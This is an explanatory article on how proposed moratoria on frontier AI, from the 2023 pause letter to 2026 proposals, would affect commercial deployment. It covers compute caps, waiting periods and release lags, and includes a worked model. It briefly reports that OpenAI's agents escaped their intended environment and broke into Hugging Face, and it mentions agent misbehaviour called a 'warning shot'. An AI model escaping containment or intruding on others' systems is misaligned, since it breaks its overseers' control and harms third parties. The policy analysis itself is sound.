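# Would a moratorium on frontier AI slow commercial deployment? The arguments for and against a pause

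## The 2023 calls for a pause

A moratorium on frontier AI is a temporary, government-imposed halt to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The word "pause" also covers a halt that companies agree on among themselves. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. No laboratory did so. Three years later, people inside the industry were making similar requests. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety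 slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slowdown.

A pause of this kind applies to training, and several stages of work lie between training and the finished models, or products built on them, that customers buy. Whether a pause would slow commercial deployment (the release of models to paying customers, and their use in those customers' work) depends on what happens in those stages and on exactly what the pause forbids. American politicians also use "moratorium" for a different proposal, which came before Congress in 2025 and would stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws but would not restrict what laboratories train.

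### The making and selling of a frontier model

Developers begin with pretraining, usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's follow-up paper for legislators, notes that this took thousands of specialised chips running for months for a model like GPT-4. Training compute, the total number of calculations, tracks a model's capabilities fairly well and is easier to measure than talent or ideas, which is why so many proposals for a pause refer to it.

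A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, for instance on worked examples and ratings of its answers, to make it more capable, more useful or safer. Testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. Testing and post-training overlap because testers report the faults they find to the people doing the training. The developer then releases the model.

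Once a model is finished, most of the work is inference, which means running the model to answer users or carry out tasks. Every answer takes computation, on much the same kind of chip as training. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI earned its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who paid to call its models from their own software. He added that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Some customers build their own products on the model. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Morgan Stanley was using GPT-4 to create a chatbot for its wealth advisers.

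A model may be released months after its training ends. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said in the same report that the company spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment (making the model pursue what its developers and users intend) after training finished. So the training run that alarmed the signatories in March 2023 had ended by mid-September 2022. A ban on new training runs imposed in October 2022 would not have kept GPT-4 off the market unless it had also covered post-training.

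### What the institute asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press about a week later. Its central request was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

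The institute argued that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It did not think that unelected technology executives should decide how far to take this. It quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of compute for new models, and answered, "That point is now." During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

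The Future of Life Institute said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It asked developers to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, among other things, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the benefits of the systems it already had. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that the pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market and that it concerned "a very small pool of actors". A company could have fully complied with the pause while continuing to sell GPT-4, improve it and build new services on it.

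How few systems the pause would have covered depends on the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4," which the letter did not define. In the FAQ, the institute suggested measuring power by training compute and pausing runs above some threshold. A threshold at GPT-4's level would have been very high for the time, and nearly all models being trained in 2023 fell below it. *Policymaking in the Pause* reproduced an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 used about 700% more training compute than Minerva, the next closest model, and 7,000% more than GPT-3.

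The pause was to last at least six months, but its full length was unclear. In April the institute described its request as a pause until the laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, with no date set for meeting that condition. It conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and in the April paper that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in that time, though a pause would "hold the moving target still" while legislators worked. A company can plan around a fixed six-month pause and, as GPT-4 shows, may have that much work left to do on a model it has already trained. A pause that ends only when systems are shown to be safe could continue after the company has released every model it had already trained.

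*Policymaking in the Pause* made seven recommendations, some of which would affect commerce more directly than the pause itself. The institute wanted accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before anyone could deploy them. It also wanted governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and to hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable for the harm they cause. The other recommendations concerned national AI agencies, leaked models, public money for safety research and the labelling of AI-generated content. Because developers could not deploy a finished model until it was certified, any delay in certification would delay deployment, whether or not training was paused. However, the paper proposed certification as permanent regulation, not as part of the six-month pause.

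### Yudkowsky's shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had been warning about advanced AI for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But his premise was much stronger than the letter's. He argued that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. The field had needed more than sixty years to reach its present capabilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, with no second try after a failure. A six-month pause would therefore accomplish very little if he was right.

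Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every such chip sold and cap the compute allowed for training any model. They would lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability. He wrote that states should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement and even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied in later notes that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country struck. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

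Yudkowsky's essay does not demand that companies withdraw their chatbots, but his proposal would affect customers far more than the Future of Life Institute's pause would. Under the institute's pause, a company could not use its chips to train a successor but could still use them to serve its existing models. Yudkowsky would have shut down the large clusters, which include much of the hardware that commercial services need for inference. The two texts appeared in the same week and the press often discussed them together, but they imply nearly opposite effects on AI products.

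### Signatories, refusals and what the laboratories did

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned publication and pranksters added false names, including Altman's.

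Support inside the leading laboratories was thin. The Decoder found that early signatories included three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer, but nobody from OpenAI. Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft could have ordered a pause, but none of them signed, as The Week's *Experts call for AI pause over risk to humanity* noted.

Pichai favoured regulation but would not commit to a moratorium. When an interviewer asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied that this would mean little if others carried on. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also said he found it hard to understand how a pause could work globally (*Bill Gates says calls to pause AI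 won't 'solve challenges'*, Reuters, 2023). The institute responded to the fear of foreign rivals by arguing that six months is too short for them to catch up.

Altman's objection was more technical and directly concerned products. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, he said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out entirely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported these remarks. The company had just announced plugins, for example, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf. On this view, some of the danger lay in deployment, which the signatories had chosen to leave out of the pause. Business Insider reported that Altman agreed with parts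 of the letter's "thrust", and a month later he told the Senate that he supported licences for the most powerful models, with a threshold based on compute or, preferably, capabilities.

Other critics rejected the premise. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, said such statements were meant to raise hype and that she would rather see strict transparency requirements than a halt to research (Narayan, Hu and colleagues, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*). Four experts whose work the letter cited voiced concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and a common complaint was that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Musk's involvement did not help the campaign, since his foundation was a major donor to the institute and by July he had launched his own AI company, xAI,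 as Fortune (2023) reported.

There is no sign that any laboratory paused because of the letter. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In October, Gizmodo (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said many of their leaders privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". Pichai, on the other side of the argument, made almost exactly the same point. The companies ignored a request that nobody enforced and that Tegmark did not expect them to honour, so their response is little evidence of what they would do under a law.

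Altman told the MIT audience that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and The Decoder (2023) reported his later statements that it had no plans to start within six months. By November he had confirmed that work on it had begun. For part of 2023, by its chief executive's account, the leading laboratory was therefore not training the named successor to GPT-4, yet it kept adding features and customers. This is limited evidence about a pause, because Altman was talking about one model and gave no indication that OpenAI had stopped other work, Google was preparing its Gemini model, and a few months is too short for a missing successor to affect which products are available. It is still consistent with the gap between training and deployment, since the products of 2023 ran on a model whose training was already over.

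OpenAI eventually paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026 because of an accident. Its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

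## What a moratorium would stop

The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have left GPT-4 on sale, while the shutdown Yudkowsky proposed that year would have removed much of the hardware it ran on. People also debated whether a halt should have a fixed term, whether companies should agree to it or a government should impose it, and whether regulators should set the threshold by training compute or, as Altman preferred, by capabilities. By late 2026 there were many more proposals, and they applied to different stages of producing and selling AI, from the supply of chips to customer access.

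The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It sets out the terms of a halt led by the United States and China. The companies' proposals are narrower. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability in *People must remain in control of the future*. These and other proposals fall into six designs, based on the activity they would restrict.

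| Design | Stage it acts on | What stays legal | Who proposes it | Direct effect on products already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Pretraining, sometimes post-training | Smaller training runs; running finished models | Future of Life Institute; Yudkowsky; Scher and colleagues | None under the 2023 letter; under the draft treaty, no large updates and inspected chips |
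| Ban above a capability level | Development of any system beyond the level | Everything below the level | Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | None while the level is above current models |
| Conditional pause | Training or release, after a failed test | Everything until a test fails | Amodei; OpenAI | None unless the tests also cover models on sale |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | Selling the model | Amodei | None |
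| Power to block or reverse releases | Release, sometimes internal use | Models that the regulator accepts | Amodei (blocking) | A reversal takes the product away |
| Halt to new data centres | Supply of computing power | Any use of existing data centres | Senator Bernie Sanders | None at first, then possible shortages |

### Caps on training compute

Scher's group measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, which would be banned from 10^23 FLOP upward.

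These limits are low enough that the cap would end frontier pretraining outright. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, and at the same efficiency one of them would reach the ban at 10^24 in under three hours.

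Existing services would stay legal, and Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use of AI chips. But providers would face new constraints. Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, under continuous inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors could limit the speed of the chips or the connections between them, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. A legal chatbot could therefore be slow or unavailable for a while, particularly if the treaty took effect before there were enough inspectors.

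Customers would probably notice the limit on post-training before the ban on pretraining. Companies improve the models they sell by training them further, and 160 H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in only about a week. Companies could still improve their products by changing the prompts and the software around the model, because neither changes the model's parameters. A bank's chatbot would keep working and might gain new tools, but the model underneath would stay close to what it was when the treaty began.

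A cap on computation also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run nine times as large today. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted, and the treaty's technical body could exempt some larger runs, such as those for self-driving vehicles. The company proposals contain no comparable restrictions. Restricting chip research would affect existing products too, since better chips are one way running a finished model becomes cheaper.

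The draft treaty, which responded to the models of August 2025, concluded that running those models could do little to advance AI research, so controls on training would be enough. It warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of the research, a halt would have to control inference too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. A treaty drafted now would probably be harder on commercial use than the 2025 text, because inspectors would need to know how people were using finished models.

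### Bans above a capability level

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would not remove any existing product from the market. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatories and described the proposal as a moratorium. According to The Decoder, Stuart Russell, who had helped with the 2023 letter, said the new statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The disagreement is understandable, because the statement prohibits a result without specifying the point at which a developer must stop.

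To enforce such a ban, a regulator would have to know what a system will be able to do before anyone finishes training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they limit compute instead because nobody can yet predict capabilities with confidence. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no one can safely test. Under the draft treaty, any unauthorised training beyond its limits is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, this makes their ban on a capability a cap on compute, which would affect products in the same way.

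OpenAI has suggested a more direct measure. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company proposes perplexity as a shared yardstick and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

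Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. If a test text has N fragments and the model gave probability pᵢ to the fragment at position i, the model's perplexity on that text is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower score is better. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before there is a product to test. But post-training, tools and extra computation per answer can make a model more capable without lowering the perplexity of the pretrained model, so a company could stay at a perplexity limit for a year and still release better products.

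Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes, in his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems a little harsh, because OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a laboratory could fail that condition. But without a number, nobody can tell whether the proposal would delay any model now in development.

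By early October 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They included members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). A moratorium on frontier AI would cover much more than one on superintelligence, because companies already sell frontier models. If it applied only to developing such models, current services would keep running, but if it also covered deployment, customers would lose access to the best models now on sale.

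### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause stops nothing until a model fails a test or passes a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. AI companies wrote such clauses into their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever it lacked the safety measures that the policy required for its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but the company would decide whether that condition had been met.

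Amodei's fifth principle would put a conditional pause into law. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He distinguishes this from a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for slowing improvements in capabilities and added that progress would "still seem fast".

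Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that thresholds would work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research and development. Under a conditional pause, a company might learn only at the end of a long project that it could not release the model, and customers could not plan around the delay. A cap on research computing would slow new models more predictably, without limiting the chips that serve users.

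### Waiting periods

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition by AI employees, has gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, because those tools did not yet exist. They did not ask anyone to pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

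Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future frontier models for a time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

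The wait restricts one use of a finished model, so a company could sell the model to the public from the first day. But a rival laboratory could buy access and use the model for its own research. Legislators would have to forbid that use, and providers would then need a way to detect it among ordinary customers' requests.

The effect on later products could be larger. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.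 Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If the modelled delays are roughly right, customers would hardly notice a 14-day wait either.

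### Powers over releases

The designs described so far mostly affect products through their successors, but a regulator that controls releases can affect products directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By November he wanted the government to be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as adding that officials should follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

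Blocking a release delays the new model until the review or refusal ends, while the company keeps selling the old one. Withdrawing a released model is much more disruptive, because customers may have built products on it. The United States has already come close to such a withdrawal without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 while the company complied with export controls. It described the administration's handling of frontier models as having few rules and little transparency.

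A power over releases alone would have almost the opposite effect to the 2023 letter. Laboratories could keep training stronger models and using them internally while customers waited, which is presumably why Amodei wants the power to cover internal use as well. Governments also could not reverse the release of an open-weight model because, as Scher and colleagues concede, there is no feasible way to stop people from running a model they have already downloaded.

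### Halts to new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Many supporters of such halts worry more about electricity prices and effects on local communities than about what laboratories train. Existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could use them for any lawful purpose, including frontier training.

The effect of a halt to construction on products would be hard to control, because companies divide a limited supply of chips between training new models and serving customers, and the halt would leave that division to them. A laboratory that put its next model first could ration its existing services or raise their prices, and commercial use would then slow before frontier training did. Scher and colleagues decided against a related measure, a ban on producing AI chips, partly because the world would lose the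 value of those chips in safe applications. The draft treaty does allow limits on annual chip production, to stop countries from building up enough hardware for a sudden breakout.

### What binds anyone now

No government has imposed a general halt on frontier training. In the United States, the main national arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord has little to do with the prohibition that the 2025 signatories wanted. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire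 outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet all these commitments and standards without delaying any training run or release.

Some laws already bind AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, though it does not make them pause. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, describes recent misbehaviour by AI agents as a "warning shot". The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

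*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and that it is possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

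## From training run to product

If a government halted frontier training, customers would notice nothing on the first day, because existing products would keep working and companies would still have finished models to release. Customers would be affected only when an expected release failed to appear or was weaker than it would have been without the halt. How soon that happened would depend mainly on the release lag, the time between the end of a model's training and its release. The size of the loss would depend on how much companies could improve their products without a new pretraining run.

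### How long finished models wait

OpenAI released GPT-4 at least six months after it finished training the model. Fortune (2023) reported that the company used that time to fine-tune GPT-4 for ease of use as well as safety, so part of the delay was ordinary product work.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the work now involved in turning a trained model into a product. A company has to build user interfaces, build classifiers to screen for dangerous uses, set up secure versions of the model with its cloud partners, and deal with legal and publicity questions. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. All of this could continue during a halt to pretraining, though a cap on post-training would rule out the extra training.

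Anthropic's Mythos models provide a more recent figure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, charts the company's public and internal models, dating each internal model by when most employees could use it. An early version of Mythos Preview appears in late February 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. General release therefore came about three and a half months after internal use began. The lag from the end of pretraining was longer, because employees could not use the model until pretraining was over.

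The same chart also shows the gap in capability between the best internal model and the best public one. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton calculated the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average of about 5 points. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress.

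The gap between internal and public models was wider in early December. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) cites two scores from a new Anthropic post, 186.3 for an internal model and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public one. The 6.9-point difference equals nearly three months of progress, although Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 less than four weeks earlier. One comparison does not establish a trend, since the gap grows between releases and shrinks after each one.

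However, there are reasons to expect it to keep growing. Patel argues that a laboratory racing towards superintelligence gains less and less from selling its best model, while releasing it distracts from building the next one. Safety concerns are also delaying releases. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, some employees doubt that their companies can safely release the strongest internal models at all. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards.

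Customers would still get new models for a while during a halt in training, because companies could gradually release those they had already trained. Anthropic's unreleased models currently represent two or three months of progress. The company would have to consider them safe to sell, but a pause might make it easier to meet that condition. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment while its next pretraining run waits, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If they fix whatever is delaying a finished model's release, customers could get that model sooner than they would have without the pretraining delay.

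### What can improve without a new pretraining run

Post-training has been a major source of recent progress. One important form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method to create reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models perform better partly because of the extra training and partly because they use more computation for each answer.

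The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. If reasoning caused the whole speedup and all earlier progress came from pretraining, reasoning would account for half of the progress since. The true share could be higher, because companies were already improving their post-training before 2024, or lower, because reinforcement learning works better on a stronger pretrained model and developers kept building stronger ones.

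METR's time horizons give a similar answer. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold increase is 48% of a tenfold one, so the speed-up accounts for the other 52% of the growth. This adds little independent support, since both measures cover much the same models over the same years.

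The analysis also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly from a small base. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. But the reasoning behind the prediction matters for a long pause, because companies could probably make good use of post-training for six months, but it is much less clear that they could do so for three years with the same pretrained models.

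METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is now another source of progress. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The acceleration itself is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

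Nostalgebraist doubts the explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for how a pause would affect customers, because reinforcement learning and AI-assisted work on post-training and software could all continue under a ban on new pretraining runs. The ban would hold back only the gains from pretraining research, which cannot reach customers until someone trains a model with the improved method.

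The best evidence that new pretraining still matters is the arrival of Mythos. Dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that it fits a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced this larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If a pause had prevented the Mythos run, customers would have missed the jump and perhaps some of the later progress, since Anthropic used the model in its own research. But Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, with no jump.

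Versions of the same pretrained model can differ in capability. In METR's chart, two internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. That compares the versions at only one moment, and several months of further post-training could add more. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run, according to a commenter on Seth Lifland's post, so Anthropic launched a new flagship without a new run.

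Smaller models mostly make a product cheaper and faster. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which gives customers much of the large model's ability at a lower cost per answer. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, under half its estimate for GPT-4. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed all three, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might not have, because it bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP.

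Tools and other software around the model can make a large difference to a product, though their effect is harder to quantify. Companies can also build them faster with an unreleased model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that having the Astra model before its general release had made his team so much more productive that some plans moved forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux was promoting his own company's model, so his estimate may be too high. Even so, if a training halt began while a company had such a model in house, its products could keep improving quickly for some time.

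Given the evidence, a reasonable central guess is that half of normal progress could continue through a six-month halt to pretraining, though anything from 30% to 70% seems defensible. Nobody has measured this share directly, because no leading company has stopped pretraining for long enough.

### A worked example

Let L be the release lag in months, P the length of the pause in months, and g the share of normal progress that companies can still deliver without pretraining. For the first L months of the pause, companies are still releasing models that finished training before it began, so customers see normal progress. Progress then falls to a fraction g of its usual rate for P months, and the shortfall grows by (1 − g) a month to a maximum of (1 − g)P.

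With L = 4, P = 6 and g = 0.5, customers notice nothing until month four. By month ten they are three months behind, so the best model they can buy is as good as the one they would otherwise have had in month seven. Using the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found a median of about 3.5 months between large steps at the frontier since November 2025, so customers would be a little less than one large step behind. The shortfall would be 4.2 months if g were 0.3 and 1.8 months if g were 0.7.

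Real releases are less regular than the formula assumes. If a company had launched a major model just before the fourth month, customers might not notice the delay in its successor until the seventh or eighth month. The formula also assumes that progress returns to its normal speed after the pause and does not speed up to make up for lost time.

The example requires companies to stop every run on the first day, as the 2023 letter did. If they may finish runs already underway, the last of those models reaches customers later. With three-month pretraining runs, the shortfall would begin in month seven instead of month four but would still reach three months. Anthropic's delay works this way, moving the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. With the same illustrative numbers, a six-week delay would leave customers about three weeks behind, starting around June 2027. Some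 of the employees moving to safety projects had worked on reinforcement learning, so post-training may also slow and customers could fall somewhat further behind.

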